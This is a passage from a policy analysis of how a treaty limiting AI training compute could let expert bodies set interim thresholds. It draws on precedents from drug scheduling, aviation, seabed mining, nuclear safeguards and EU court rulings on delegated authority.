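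ICAO's members can accept a two-thirds vote partly because each can depart from a rule it finds unacceptable. Without this opt-out, states would have more reason to demand a veto, which the United States and China have in MIRI's draft, or an early expiry date.

ICAO's rules for flight over the high seas come closest to what a compute ban would need, because they bind every member without exception. But no state has its own airspace there, so the Council's rules don't override any national law. Data centres are nearly always on some state's territory, and a compute limit would override that state's decision about what its companies may do.

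## Other treaties in which an organ's decision binds first

Governments cast the deciding votes at ICAO, but for about fifteen years from 1949 the World Health Organization (WHO) decided which new drugs came under international control. It acted on its scientists' advice, and the states that had joined the arrangement had to comply without a vote. In 1961 governments agreed to give the decision to a commission of states, which still makes it.

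### When WHO's findings bound states

Drug treaties had the problem that compute thresholds have now, because chemists invented new drugs faster than governments could amend treaties. Under the Hague Convention of 1912, each state judged for itself whether a new substance was dangerous. At a conference in Geneva in 1924–25, Egypt proposed that findings by the League of Nations' Health Committee should bind every party. One delegate called this "an unreserved surrender of sovereign authority", and the proposal lost by 17 votes to 2. The Committee could only recommend controls, which then applied among the states that accepted them.

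Six years later governments agreed to much the same thing in the 1931 drug convention. The convention limited each country's manufacture of narcotics to medical and scientific needs, and such a system works badly if a drug counts as a narcotic in one country but not in another. A Health Committee finding that a new drug was addictive now bound all the parties. However, the rule covered only drugs derived from opium or coca. By the end of the decade German chemists had made pethidine, a painkiller with effects like morphine's, from ordinary chemicals.

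The United Nations' *Protocol Bringing under International Control Drugs Outside the Scope of the Convention* (1948), known as the Paris Protocol, closed this gap. Any party could report a suspect drug. If WHO found the drug addictive, or convertible into an addictive drug, WHO "shall decide" which of two existing sets of controls applied, and the parties "shall apply" them once notified. The parties had no objection period and no opt-out. WHO could revise its finding, but a government that still disagreed could only leave the Protocol, which it could do after the first five years with six to eighteen months' notice, depending on the date it gave notice.

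The first case began on 17 October 1950, when the United States reported fourteen drugs. WHO decided that twelve of them needed control, and on 5 March 1951 the UN Secretary-General began notifying the parties. The process took 139 days, including 64 spent forwarding letters between New York, WHO and the governments. If the largest AI training runs grew 4.5-fold a year, they would become about 1.8 times as large in that time, so even a process that relied on 1950s post would be fast enough for a compute threshold.

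By 1956 WHO had put more than thirty drugs under control in this way, more than all the other drug treaties combined. Only 47 states had joined the Protocol by then, compared with about 70 for the 1931 convention. But they included all eleven main drug-manufacturing countries named in the Protocol, which had the most to lose.

WHO's power was narrow, which probably made it easier to accept. WHO chose which drugs to control, but the 1931 convention had already set the controls, which left medical use legal. The Protocol also excluded raw opium, coca leaf and cannabis. An AI treaty could likewise fix the duties in its articles and let experts decide only which training runs they cover. That decision would be less purely scientific than WHO's. Researchers can test whether a drug is addictive, but no test can determine whether a limit should be 3 × 10^23 or 10^24 FLOP, because the answer depends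 partly on how much risk states will accept.

The Protocol also let the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a UN body of member states, provisionally impose the stricter set of controls on all parties while WHO was considering a drug. Governments therefore acted first and experts made the final decision, which is the reverse of an interim compute threshold. The Commission used this power in 1951 for the two American drugs that WHO had not finished examining, and both later came under permanent control. After that, WHO worked quickly enough that the Commission did not need the power again, at least up to 1956.

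The United States had wanted controls to start automatically as soon as any party reported a drug. One objection was that a government could report a harmless drug to hold up its manufacture for months and gain a commercial advantage. An interim compute threshold that any party could trigger by a report could be abused in the same way.

### Why governments took the final word back

Under Article 3 of the United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961*, the World Health Organization examines a drug and makes a recommendation, and the Commission on Narcotic Drugs decides by simple majority whether to follow it. The decision binds each party from the day it receives notice, including those not among the Commission's 53 current members. A party has 90 days to ask the UN's Economic and Social Council for a review, but the decision stays in effect in the meantime.

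The Commission still can't add a drug that WHO has not recommended. *Scheduling in the international drug control system* (Hallam, Bewley-Taylor and Jelsma, 2014) explains that the Commission is supposed to accept WHO's medical findings and to refuse a recommendation only on social or administrative grounds. The treaties hardly define those grounds.

WHO does not seem to have lost the power to make the final decision through any mistake. By early 1952, when WHO had made only its first decisions under the Paris Protocol, the UN Secretariat had already drafted a new convention that gave this power to the Commission. UN officials of the time described the Protocol's procedure as fast and workable.

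The arguments for a vote of states predated that draft. In 1947 the Secretariat had pointed out that the decision to put a drug under control is partly medical and partly administrative, and that the administrative part belonged with the Commission. Britain argued in 1948 that the Commission would also be quicker. But WHO promised to be prompt, and many of the Commission's members did not want responsibility for what they saw as a technical question, so WHO prevailed that time.

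The change in scope by 1961 may have mattered more. The Conference's Final Act lists three aims: to replace the existing treaties with one, to reduce the number of drug control bodies, and to control the production of raw materials. None of these required taking the decision away from WHO. But the new convention put opium, coca leaf and cannabis on the same lists as laboratory drugs. Decisions about those plants affect farmers, police and long-standing customs, and governments had never let WHO make binding decisions about them. On this evidence, governments most likely took back the final decision mainly because the decisions had become more political, rather than because of the experts' record.

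The early draft would have let each government reject a decision within sixty days. The final convention dropped that right in return for giving governments a collective vote, so they cannot opt out individually as ICAO's members still can.

The Commission usually follows WHO's recommendations, but not when the subject is sensitive. In January 2019 WHO recommended taking cannabis off the list reserved for especially dangerous drugs. The Commission agreed in December 2020, by 27 votes to 25, and adopted none of WHO's other proposals on cannabis. The decision took 23 months, about five times as long as for the first group of drugs in 1950–51. Cannabis is an extreme case, but a compute threshold affecting a handful of very large companies could easily become another.

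The 1971 convention on psychotropic substances gives experts even less weight. Commission decisions require a two-thirds vote, and a state can decline to apply some of the controls the Commission adopts. In 2007 the Commission considered a WHO recommendation to relax the controls on dronabinol, a form of the main active ingredient of cannabis that doctors use against nausea in cancer patients. The members never voted. According to Hallam and colleagues, the chair accepted an American proposal to decide by consensus after seeing "a lot of nodding". When the Netherlands forced a vote in 2014, the change received nine of the 36 votes it needed. Hallam and colleagues would either abolish the Commission's power to reject WHO's advice or require it to justify each rejection under published criteria. An AI treaty could likewise require a council to justify cancelling an interim value under published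 criteria.

WHO's power over new listings also depends on funding. Its expert committee is supposed to meet at least every two years, but a lack of funds once delayed its regular meetings for six years.

### Provisional control after 1961

Under Article 3 of the Single Convention, the Commission can require parties to "apply provisionally to that substance all measures of control" used for drugs on the main list while a new drug is under consideration. The order is binding and has no fixed time limit, lasting until the Commission makes its final decision.

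States have hardly used provisional control. In 1981 they seriously considered it for pentazocine, an opioid painkiller, but decided against it and put the drug through the normal procedure, which took until 1984. The United Kingdom invoked provisional controls against mephedrone, a stimulant, in 2014, but under the 1971 convention, which leaves each state free to ignore them. Hallam and colleagues call this the first use in one passage and mention a single earlier use in another, so there was at most one before 2014.

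They would like it to stay rare, because the controls take effect before any scientist has reviewed the drug and may cut patients off from a useful medicine. An interim compute threshold issued by experts would avoid the problem of acting before expert review. It is less clear why governments did not use the power. Perhaps few emergencies arose, or perhaps a commission of states is slow to recognise one. If the second explanation is right and an AI treaty gives emergency powers only to its council, the council may never use them.

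### A number for states that submit none

The 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs let experts keep one binding power, over estimates of how much of each narcotic a state needs. Every state submits these estimates each year for medicine and science, and they limit how much it may make and import. If a state submits nothing by the deadline, Article 12 provides that the International Narcotics Control Board "shall, as far as possible, establish the estimates". Other states may not knowingly export more to that state than the estimates allow.

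Krishnamoorthy (1962), who attended the 1961 conference for the Board's predecessor, notes that the Board should cooperate with the government concerned where practicable but has "unfettered powers" if the government doesn't respond. He may have read the clause generously, since he was describing his own institution's future, but the text supports him.

The Economic and Social Council elects the Board's members, who serve as individuals. The original convention provided for eleven, with three chosen from a list of medical and pharmaceutical experts nominated by WHO and eight from candidates nominated by governments. While in office, members may not hold a position that would impair their impartiality. The 1925 rule was formally stricter because it ruled out any post that made a member directly dependent on a government.

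Suppose a country submits no estimate for morphine and the Board sets it at 40 kg. Exporters can then supply no more than that for the year. If hospitals need 60 kg, the government can file a supplementary estimate with an explanation. The Board's estimate applies until the state acts, which gives a careless or obstructive government a reason to act. The Board uses this power routinely because some states miss the deadline every year.

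Under the original convention, the Board could change an estimate that a state had submitted only with that state's consent. A 1972 amendment lets the Board establish and publish its own figure if the two cannot agree. States thus gave an expert body more say over quantities during roughly the same period in which they took back the listing of drugs.

A similar rule would fit an AI treaty well. Each party could declare the chips or training compute it planned to use in the coming year, and the secretariat would set a figure for any party that failed to do so. Chip-exporting states would have to respect that figure. This would be easier to negotiate than a power over the general threshold, because a government could avoid the secretariat's figure by declaring its own. However, the rule would not help with updating a threshold that applies to every party.

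### Provisional rules for the deep seabed

The International Seabed Authority regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. Under Article 162 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, its Council of 36 member states can adopt the Authority's rules on exploration and mining and apply them "provisionally, pending approval by the Assembly", which consists of all the Authority's members. These provisional rules are the nearest match in legal form to an interim compute threshold, except that a council of states issues them rather than a technical body.

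The provisional rules have no end date and remain in effect until the Assembly approves them or the Council amends them in light of the Assembly's views. If the Assembly refuses to approve them, it sends the matter back to the Council, and the rules apply in the meantime. A majority of all the members therefore can't end a provisional rule by itself, whereas under MIRI's draft one government can end an emergency order by withholding its approval.

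The Council can adopt these rules only by consensus, so any one of its 36 member states can block their adoption. A Legal and Technical Commission of experts drafts the rules, and the Council must take its recommendations into account but can depart from them.

The Council has adopted rules on exploration for three kinds of mineral deposit, in 2000, 2010 and 2012. The Assembly approved each set within days, so the provisional period made almost no difference. The Authority's staff regulations appear to have been provisional the longest, for about a year from July 2000, but they affected few people outside its offices in Jamaica.

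The Council has struggled to agree on rules for actual mining. In 2021 the Pacific state of Nauru invoked a clause that gave the Council two years to complete them. The deadline passed in July 2023 without an agreement, and the Council was still negotiating two years later. Its power to apply rules provisionally has not helped, because it must first agree on the rules.

The exploration rules contain a power closer to MIRI's thirty-day order. If an incident threatens serious harm to the marine environment, the Authority's Secretary-General must take immediate temporary measures, which last "no longer than 90 days" or until the Council decides what to do. The Secretary-General acts alone, and the measures are binding before the states decide. But they apply to a company at a particular site, and the company has accepted them in its contract. There is no well-known case of their use. Critics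 have accused the Authority's secretariat of being too close to the mining companies, which might make it slow to act.

The equivalent in an AI treaty would be a power to halt one training run for 90 days. States might accept that more readily than a power to change the threshold for everyone, especially if developers agreed to it when they registered a run.

### Recommendations that expire but do not bind

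Under the International Health Regulations, WHO's Director-General can declare an international public health emergency after hearing a committee of experts, and then issue temporary recommendations on matters such as travel, screening and vaccination. This power covers the whole world, but the Regulations define the recommendations as "non-binding advice". They expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them.

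The Director-General declared eight such emergencies between 2009 and 2024. The experts only advise. In July 2022, nine members of the mpox committee opposed declaring an emergency and six supported it, but Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared one without needing confirmation from a council of states.

Governments feel free to ignore the advice. When WHO declared the Covid-19 emergency on 30 January 2020, it recommended no restrictions on travel or trade. The next day the United States announced that it would bar most foreign travellers who had recently been in China, and many other countries closed their borders to some travellers. Under the Regulations, a state that goes further than WHO advises must report its reasons.

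The expiry rule has also been weaker in practice than on paper. Temporary recommendations are supposed to end by the second yearly World Health Assembly after an emergency is declared. Polio was declared an emergency in May 2014, so its recommendations should have ended in 2015, but the Director-General was still extending them more than ten years after the declaration. States had little reason to object, since they could ignore the recommendations and most of them wanted polio eradicated. They would watch the end date of a binding compute limit more closely.

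### The IAEA's significant quantities

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material to check that states do not divert it to weapons. Its standard agreement with states aims to detect the diversion of "significant quantities" in good time, but does not define that amount. In the 1970s the IAEA's staff worked out figures with a standing group of technical advisers. A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. This is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a first nuclear bomb, allowing for losses in production.

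Inspectors plan their visits and measurements around the figures, which therefore help determine how often a plant operator sees an inspector and how large a discrepancy causes alarm. The figures are not legal limits, and a state may hold tonnes of plutonium if it declares them. States accepted the phrase in a treaty and left the number to technical staff. The European Commission similarly supplied its own figure of 10^23 FLOP for general-purpose AI models.

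The IAEA still uses the figures from the 1970s, even though no conference has to vote on changing them. In the 1990s Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that the figures were about eight times too high, because a skilled designer needs far less plutonium. The figures can be defended on the ground that they describe a beginner's first bomb. Lowering them would also require more precise measurements and more inspections, which member states would have to pay for. Whoever is right, giving experts the power to change a number does not ensure that they will. A compute threshold set by a secretariat could also become outdated if lowering it meant more work on the same budget.

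### How often treaties let a majority decide

These powers are exceptions. A survey of 691 environmental treaties signed between 1857 and 2015 found that 335 had rules for their own amendment. Some had several sets of rules, for instance one for the articles and another for the annexes, so the survey covers 491 procedures in all. These are classified by whether one state can block a change for everyone and whether a state that dislikes a change can stay out of it.

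| Type of procedure | What a state that objects can do | Share of the 491 procedures | Average amendments per treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard veto | Block the change for everyone | About 34% | 0.87 |
| Soft veto | Block its adoption, or let it pass and stay out | 20% | 0.62 |
| Soft majority | Stay out, but not block it | Over 39% | 2.75 |
| Hard majority | Accept it or leave the treaty | 6% | 1.40 |

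More than half of the procedures therefore give every state a veto, and the researchers found no trend away from this. Treaties with soft majority rules change most often, partly because they tend to be large treaties with long technical annexes. The rule itself may therefore explain only part of the difference.

A ban on training above a certain amount of compute would need a hard majority rule, for the same reason that made ICAO's opt-out unsuitable. Only 30 procedures are of this type. In 16 of them, a change can bind a state that voted against it and remains in the treaty, and most of these cover minor matters. The few that allow important changes had never been used to make one.

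Under the soft majority type, by contrast, parties to the same treaty can end up with different obligations. Parties to the Stockholm Convention on long-lasting toxic chemicals have kept it up to date with the science by repeatedly adding substances to its original list of twelve. But by the time of the survey, Australia had accepted none of 20 additions, India eight and China eleven.

Treaties that include the United States or Russia are more likely to have a hard veto. China's treaties more often have soft majority rules, partly because China has signed fewer agreements and tends to join large global ones. If a compute treaty began with the United States and China, as MIRI's would, this pattern suggests that each would have a veto.

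At least one treaty offers an encouraging exception for numerical limits. Under the Montreal Protocol on substances that damage the ozone layer, the parties can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the production limits for chemicals already on its lists. The new limits bind every party about six months later, without ratification. The parties have done this several times since 1990, each time by consensus, with advice from panels of scientists and engineers.

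### Where experts act alone

Experts or international officials can exercise several of the powers in the drug, seabed, health and nuclear examples without a vote of states. The League's Health Committee had one such power under the 1931 drug convention, and WHO had one under the Paris Protocol. The Narcotics Control Board, the Seabed Authority's Secretary-General, WHO's Director-General and the IAEA's staff have the others. The Director-General's advice and the IAEA's figures do not bind states. Each of the Board's estimates applies to one country, and each of the Secretary-General's measures applies to one mining operation.

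Under the 1931 convention and the Paris Protocol, experts' findings bound all the parties at once, but those findings were final rather than interim. None of the treaties in this section lets experts set a number that binds every state until governments decide, though all the elements of such a power exist in different treaties.

| Power | Who decides | Does it bind? | For how long | Who can undo it | Use |
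|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Protocol, listing a drug | WHO, on its experts' advice | Yes | No end date | WHO | More than 30 drugs by 1956 |
| Paris Protocol, provisional control | Commission of states | Yes | Until WHO decides | WHO, by its decision | Once by 1956, for two drugs |
| Single Convention, listing a drug | Commission of states, on WHO's recommendation | Yes | No end date | The Commission, or the Economic and Social Council on appeal | Regular |
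| Single Convention, provisional control | Commission of states | Yes | Until its final decision | The Commission | At most once by 2014 |
| Single Convention, missing estimates | Board of independent experts | Yes, for one country's supply | One year | The state, by filing an estimate the Board accepts | Every year |
| Seabed Authority, provisional rules | Council of 36 states, by consensus | Yes | Until the Assembly approves or the Council amends them | The Council | Three sets of exploration rules, plus internal rules |
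| Seabed Authority, emergency measures | Secretary-General | Yes, for a mining company | Up to 90 days | The Council | No well-known case |
| WHO temporary recommendations | Director-General, after hearing experts | No | Three months, renewable | The Director-General | Eight emergencies declared from 2009 to 2024 |
| IAEA significant quantities | Agency staff, with technical advisers | Not on states; guides inspections | No end date | The Agency | In constant use, unchanged since the 1970s |

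## Consent and legitimacy: arguments, court rulings and surveys

A treaty that let its technical body set interim compute thresholds would bind states to limits they had never voted on. Defenders reply that states consented to this arrangement when they ratified the treaty. International lawyers have argued for decades about whether such consent is enough, often over environmental treaties, which also have to keep up with science.

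### Consenting to a procedure and consenting to a number

Bodansky (1999), in *The Legitimacy of International Governance*, distinguishes general from specific consent. A state gives general consent when it accepts a way of making rules, and specific consent when it accepts a particular rule. Similarly, a government can accept a court's jurisdiction in advance or agree to submit one named dispute. By ratifying MIRI's agreement, a government would consent specifically to a limit of 10^24 FLOP, but only generally to any limit the Director-General later ordered.

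The defenders argue that general consent is enough, because a state that joins such a treaty knows that its obligations will change, and no rule of international law stops states from letting others make binding decisions for them. Scott argues in *The Dynamic Evolution of International Environmental Law* that the new procedures in environmental treaties stretch the traditional rules without departing significantly from consent.

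Helfer (2007), in *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking*, doubts that advance consent to a procedure solves the problem of binding states to rules they later oppose. He cites Christian Tomuschat, a German international lawyer, who called advance consent to majority amendments "a pure legal fiction". Helfer's own objection is more practical. No world police force can make a state comply, so a government that dislikes a new rule may simply ignore it, and is more likely to do so the more burdensome the rule is. Having agreed to the procedure years earlier does not reduce that burden. Helfer therefore sees a trade-off, in which rules that bind without consent cover more states but leave more of them tempted to cheat. He doubts that the right to withdraw solves this, since leaving a treaty is often very difficult in practice.

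The trade-off does not arise in problems where each state gains by complying as long as the others do too. Helfer counts the fight against terrorism among these. Less than three weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council required all 191 member states to act against terrorist financing. The main provisions came from a convention that only four states had ratified. Protecting the global environment is harder, because each state does best if the others cut pollution and it does not.

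A government's incentive to comply with a compute limit depends on what it believes about the danger. If it expects a training run above the limit to endanger everyone, itself included, it has reason to comply once it is sure that others will. A government that mainly expects the run to produce a better model than its rivals have would prefer to cheat while the others comply. Experts would therefore find it easiest to bind governments that already shared their view of the danger.

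Environmental treaties usually keep some protection for states that disagree. Helfer draws on Jutta Brunnée's 2002 article on lawmaking under these treaties, which called ordinary treaty-making too slow to keep up with environmental decline. If a majority can adopt a change, each state normally still has to ratify it. If a change takes effect without ratification, the parties usually adopt it by consensus, or an objecting state can stay out. The Montreal Protocol's adjustments are a rare exception, because a two-thirds majority can bind every party without ratification, but that majority must include majorities of both the developed and the developing countries. Helfer considered the procedure untested among deeply divided states, since no adjustment had yet needed a vote. An expert body with the power to set interim thresholds would act before anyone knew whether the parties were divided.

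Parliaments lose influence as well. Bodansky points out that under the faster amendment procedures, the executive usually decides whether to object, so a new standard can take effect without the legislature's explicit consent. An objection period of several months at least gives a parliament time to hold a debate and put pressure on ministers, while a thirty-day order that applies at once gives it almost none. Parliaments have more reason to mind this than they would with a traditional treaty between states, because a compute threshold determines what private companies may do.

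### How much authority states would hand over

*The Concept of International Delegation* (Bradley and Kelley, 2008) defines delegation as two or more states authorising an international body to make decisions or take actions. The powers can be binding or non-binding, and narrow or broad. A council of states counts as an international body, so states delegate even if no expert sets a threshold.

Bradley and Kelley class the power to revise a treaty's annexes as regulatory and the power to amend the treaty itself as legislative, though they acknowledge that the line can blur. Lowering a limit in an annex from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP looks like regulation. But if the same power let experts lower the limit to 10^20, they could extend a rule for large developers to almost everyone who trains a language model, and many parliaments would call that a new law.

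How much authority states give up depends on the body's independence and the legal effect of its decisions. The table applies Bradley and Kelley's main factors to the thirty-day order in MIRI's draft.

| Factor | States give up more when | MIRI's thirty-day order |
|---|---|---|
| Legal effect | Decisions are binding and enforceable | Binding at once |
| Mandate | It is vague | Vague: "inaction poses a security risk" |
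| Procedure | The body can act without the states | The Director-General acts alone |
| Oversight | States have little control afterwards | Strong control for the United States and China, none for the others |
| Exit | Leaving is difficult | Twelve months' notice, after disabling or giving up larger clusters |

The fourth row matters most for the negotiations. Bradley and Kelley note that some members can firmly control a body that is nearly independent of others, as with the World Bank. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would give up little because either can end the order, while India or France would give up a great deal.

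*When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?* (Koremenos, 2008) found, in a data set drawn from the UN's treaty collection, that almost half of all international agreements delegate something, most often the settling of disputes. Delegation to outside bodies is more common when there are many different parties, when the future is uncertain and when agreements are hard to enforce. A compute treaty would have all of these problems, so states might plausibly delegate under one, though they seldom delegate rule-making.

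If governments refused to grant a formal power, they might turn to informal agreements among a few states rather than a vote of all states. Krisch (2013) finds that traditional treaty-making has come under only limited pressure, while informal institutions, which often have few members and can act faster, have become more prominent. A handful of governments could agree on a compute threshold and then expect chip buyers in other states to respect it. Those states would have given neither general nor specific consent.

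### Standards other than consent

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) argues that consent is the wrong test of legitimacy, or at least an incomplete one. Buchanan and Keohane call an institution legitimate if it has the right to rule, meaning that those subject to its rules have a reason to comply that does not depend on whether they like a particular rule. An interim threshold needs this kind of authority more than most rules do, because states have to comply with it before they have had time to examine it.

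Buchanan and Keohane give three reasons why state consent cannot make an institution legitimate. Many governments are undemocratic and abuse their citizens, so their consent cannot confer legitimacy. A weak democracy may sign only because staying out would harm it too much. And the longer the chain of delegation from voters to officials, the less the voters' choice affects what the officials do. Buchanan and Keohane still presume that an institution is illegitimate if it lacks the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights. They suggest that states could reaffirm the treaty from time to time as one test of that consent.

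By Buchanan and Keohane's argument, China's consent would add little to a compute treaty's moral standing, but the treaty could hardly work without it. Their argument is about who has the right to rule, and a treaty's drafters also have to get powerful states to cooperate.

Under Buchanan and Keohane's standard, an institution has a stronger claim to legitimacy the more of three conditions it meets: it does not persist in serious injustices, no feasible alternative would provide its benefits much better, and its conduct matches its declared goals and procedures. The second condition is hard for an interim power to meet. If a council of states could meet by video within 48 hours and decide by majority, experts acting alone would save only two days. They would save much more time if the council needed consensus. On the third condition, Buchanan and Keohane cite evidence that in the 1990s the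 International Monetary Fund relaxed its lending conditions for countries with rich and powerful patrons. A technical body that found reasons to raise the threshold whenever a large member's company needed it would lose its claim to legitimacy in the same way.

Buchanan and Keohane also want institutions to justify their important decisions in public, in enough detail for outsiders to challenge them. A secretariat that lowered a limit after an alarming test might be unable to publish that much detail, because it could help someone build a dangerous model. The secretariat could show the evidence in confidence to the parties and a few independent reviewers, but this would satisfy governments better than the public. Buchanan and Keohane presume that an institution is illegitimate if it persistently withholds what outsiders need to judge it.

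Bodansky (2007), in *The Concept of Legitimacy in International Law*, recommends asking how much authority an institution has, what type it is and which issues it covers. This approach seems the most useful for an interim threshold, because a thirty-day order to report more training runs needs much less justification than a lasting ban on them, even if the same official signs both.

### Which part of the number is technical

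Setting the threshold is only partly a technical matter, though supporters of expert powers often present it as one. Specialists can estimate how much compute a developer used, how capability rises with compute, and how quickly better algorithms reduce the amount needed. They can also test what a model can do. But Erben and colleagues, who were advising the EU on which models to cover and when to change the threshold, found such questions hard to answer "from a purely scientific perspective". They add that some of the difficulties would go away if policymakers made their goals clear.

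A simple cost-benefit rule shows where expert knowledge runs out. Suppose a regulator forbids a group of training runs whenever

p × H > C

Here p is the probability that the runs lead to a disaster, H is the damage it would do, and C is the value the runs would produce if allowed. If, for illustration, p is 1 in 10,000 and C is $1 billion, forbidding the runs is worthwhile if H exceeds $10 trillion. If the experts can say only that p lies between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, the break-even value of H could be anywhere from $1 trillion to $100 trillion.

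Better research could narrow the range for p, but governments would still have to decide how heavily to weigh a million deaths, and whether to accept a small chance of catastrophe in return for new medicines. Two governments could accept the same estimates and still want limits that differ by a factor of ten.

When a limit drops from 10^24 to 3 × 10^23 FLOP, the cost C also falls on particular developers, those who wanted to train models between the two limits. Companies that only train smaller models lose nothing, and larger runs were already banned. The affected developers may be concentrated in a few countries, while everyone shares the gain in safety. Whether these developers should bear the cost, and whether others should compensate them, are ordinary political decisions.

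Setting the standard of proof can look purely scientific, but it also involves a value judgement about whether a false alarm or a missed danger is worse. If a test gives a 70% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, a scientist might want to wait for 95% before publishing a finding. A regulator who waits accepts the risk in the meantime.

Technical bodies in other fields also make political choices. A medicines agency that approves a drug accepts that some patients will suffer side effects, and a central bank that raises interest rates expects some people to lose their jobs. Parliaments still leave such decisions to specialists, usually after giving them a goal. The political choices in a threshold are therefore a strong reason for governments to set the goal themselves, but a weaker reason for them to choose every number.

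### Short terms and rules agreed in advance

If an interim threshold lasts only a short time, a state spends less time bound by a number it has not accepted. How much that helps depends on whether the effects can be undone. If a paused training run left 100,000 chips idle for thirty days at a rental price of $2 an hour each, the loss would be about $144 million, or less if the developer could use them for other work. Governments can compensate a company for that loss, but not easily for losing its lead to a competitor abroad that ignored the order.

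Critics also object that states cannot foresee what they are agreeing to, which a rule agreed in advance would address better than an expiry date. The treaty could name a set of tests and provide that, if any model passes them, the limit falls to a third of that model's training compute. A model trained with 4 × 10^23 FLOP would lower the limit to about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The parties would have approved the formula, and the experts would only have to run the tests and do the division. However, the rule would not cover dangers that the tests did not measure, and unexpected dangers are the main reason for having an emergency power.

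Drafters could instead let the experts choose any limit within a range, such as 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP. A parliament would then know the strictest limit it might face before ratifying the treaty, and could refuse if that was too strict. This comes close to specific consent and leaves the experts some judgement. But the lower end has to be a compromise. If it is too high, the experts can't respond to the most worrying discoveries, and if it is extremely low, parliaments are again agreeing in advance to almost any limit the experts choose.

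### Two European rulings on delegated discretion

European judges have had to decide how much discretion can be delegated. In the 1950s the High Authority, the executive of the European Coal and Steel Community, ran a scheme to even out the price of scrap iron by charging steelmakers a levy that subsidised expensive imported scrap. It left much of the work, including calculating what each company owed, to two private-law bodies in Brussels. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged the order to pay its share, and the Court of Justice annulled the order in June 1958.

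The Court objected that the two bodies had escaped duties that bound the High Authority, such as giving reasons for decisions. An authority can't pass on more power than it has. The Court also objected to the breadth of the bodies' discretion. The High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers, which a court could check against objective criteria, but not a wide discretion that amounted to making economic policy, because responsibility would then move to the delegate. The High Authority had kept the right to refuse to approve the bodies' decisions, but the Court did not think this was enough.

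That last point weakens the common argument that experts may have broad discretion in using interim powers as long as a council can overrule them. Under the reasoning in *Meroni*, a vague mandate remains a problem even if someone else has a veto. But the ruling does not bind states that write a new treaty. It concerned an institution delegating its own powers to private bodies, whereas the parties to a compute treaty would grant the power to the technical body directly.

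The ruling could still matter if the EU joined. In 1977 the Court examined a draft agreement between the Community, some of its members and Switzerland to create an international fund to take surplus barges out of service. The Court saw no need to decide whether the Community could delegate powers to such a fund, because the draft defined the fund's powers so precisely that they were merely executive. It rejected the agreement for other reasons. A compute treaty with a vague emergency clause would raise the question the Court left open.

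The second ruling was more favourable to expert powers. A 2012 EU regulation allows the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency, to restrict or ban short selling in an emergency. Short sellers sell borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. The United Kingdom, then a member state, asked the Court to strike down the power, relying partly on *Meroni*. One of the Court's advocates general, who give it independent opinions, also wanted to annul the power, arguing that the legislature had used the wrong legal basis.

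In January 2014 the Court upheld ESMA's power. ESMA may act only if a threat to financial markets or financial stability crosses borders and national authorities have not dealt with it adequately. It must consult other bodies first. Its measures lapse after three months unless it renews them, and courts can review them. The Court treated the duty to consult and the measures' temporary nature as limits on ESMA's discretion. In EU law, a short duration therefore counts in favour of a power given to an expert body, but as one limit among several.

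ESMA later used this power to set an interim number. Investors normally had to report a short position to their national regulator when it reached 0.2% of a company's share capital. On 16 March 2020, as stock markets fell early in the Covid-19 pandemic, ESMA lowered the threshold to 0.1%. It renewed the measure three times, then let it lapse in March 2021. The threshold went back to 0.2% until January 2022, when a Commission delegated act made 0.1% permanent.

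The ESMA case is closer to an interim compute threshold than anything in the treaties on aviation, drugs or the seabed. ESMA put a number into force immediately for everyone concerned, the number had an end date, and a political institution later adopted it. The case also shows the weakness of an end date, because the old number returned for ten months even though ESMA had come to favour the lower one. But the stakes were much smaller, since a 0.1% position only had to be reported. The voting members of ESMA's board are also the heads of the national regulators, so the board resembles a council of officials more than a panel of scientists.

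Compared with the standards in these two rulings, MIRI's emergency clause is imprecise, though its time limit is strict. An order under it lasts a third as long as one of ESMA's measures, but the trigger is a few words about security risk, with no list of criteria and no duty to consult anyone. Drafters could bring the clause much closer to what the Court accepted in 2014 by naming the kinds of evidence that justify an order and requiring the Director-General to consult the scientific committee first.

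### When a treaty decision has no force at home

A numerical limit can bind a state under international law without binding any company in that state. The US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit addressed this gap in August 2006 in *NRDC v. EPA*, a case about the Montreal Protocol. The Protocol bans developed countries from producing methyl bromide, an ozone-depleting pesticide, from 2005, except for uses the parties agree are critical. In 2004 the parties allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for such uses in 2005, of which no more than 7,659 tonnes could be newly produced.

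The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put the exemption into a federal regulation. The Natural Resources Defense Council, which also criticised the IAEA's significant quantities, sued, arguing that the regulation allowed too much new production while companies still had large stocks, contrary to conditions the parties had set in their decisions.

The court rejected the challenge. It held that the decisions the parties took after the United States ratified the Protocol were political commitments, not law that American courts could enforce. Other governments could insist on them through diplomacy. If the decisions counted as federal law, the court reasoned, an international body would be making American law without a vote in Congress or a new treaty approved by the Senate, which would raise serious constitutional problems.

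The court left open whether such delegations are constitutional. According to Bradley and Kelley, it read the delegation as non-binding to avoid that question. The Protocol also has a clause making its adjustments binding but none for decisions on critical uses, so a treaty with clearer wording might fare better. Even that might not be enough. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a judgment of the International Court of Justice was not automatically enforceable in American courts, although the United States had a treaty obligation to comply with it.

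Congress would therefore have to pass a statute giving interim compute thresholds legal force in the United States, and do so before the first emergency. The Clean Air Act is a precedent. It directs the EPA to speed up its own phase-out of a chemical if the Montreal Protocol's schedule becomes stricter, but the EPA still has to issue a regulation each time. Federal agencies normally have to invite public comments on a draft and then wait at least thirty days after publishing the final rule before it takes effect. If the United States followed that procedure, a thirty-day order would expire before any American company had to obey it.

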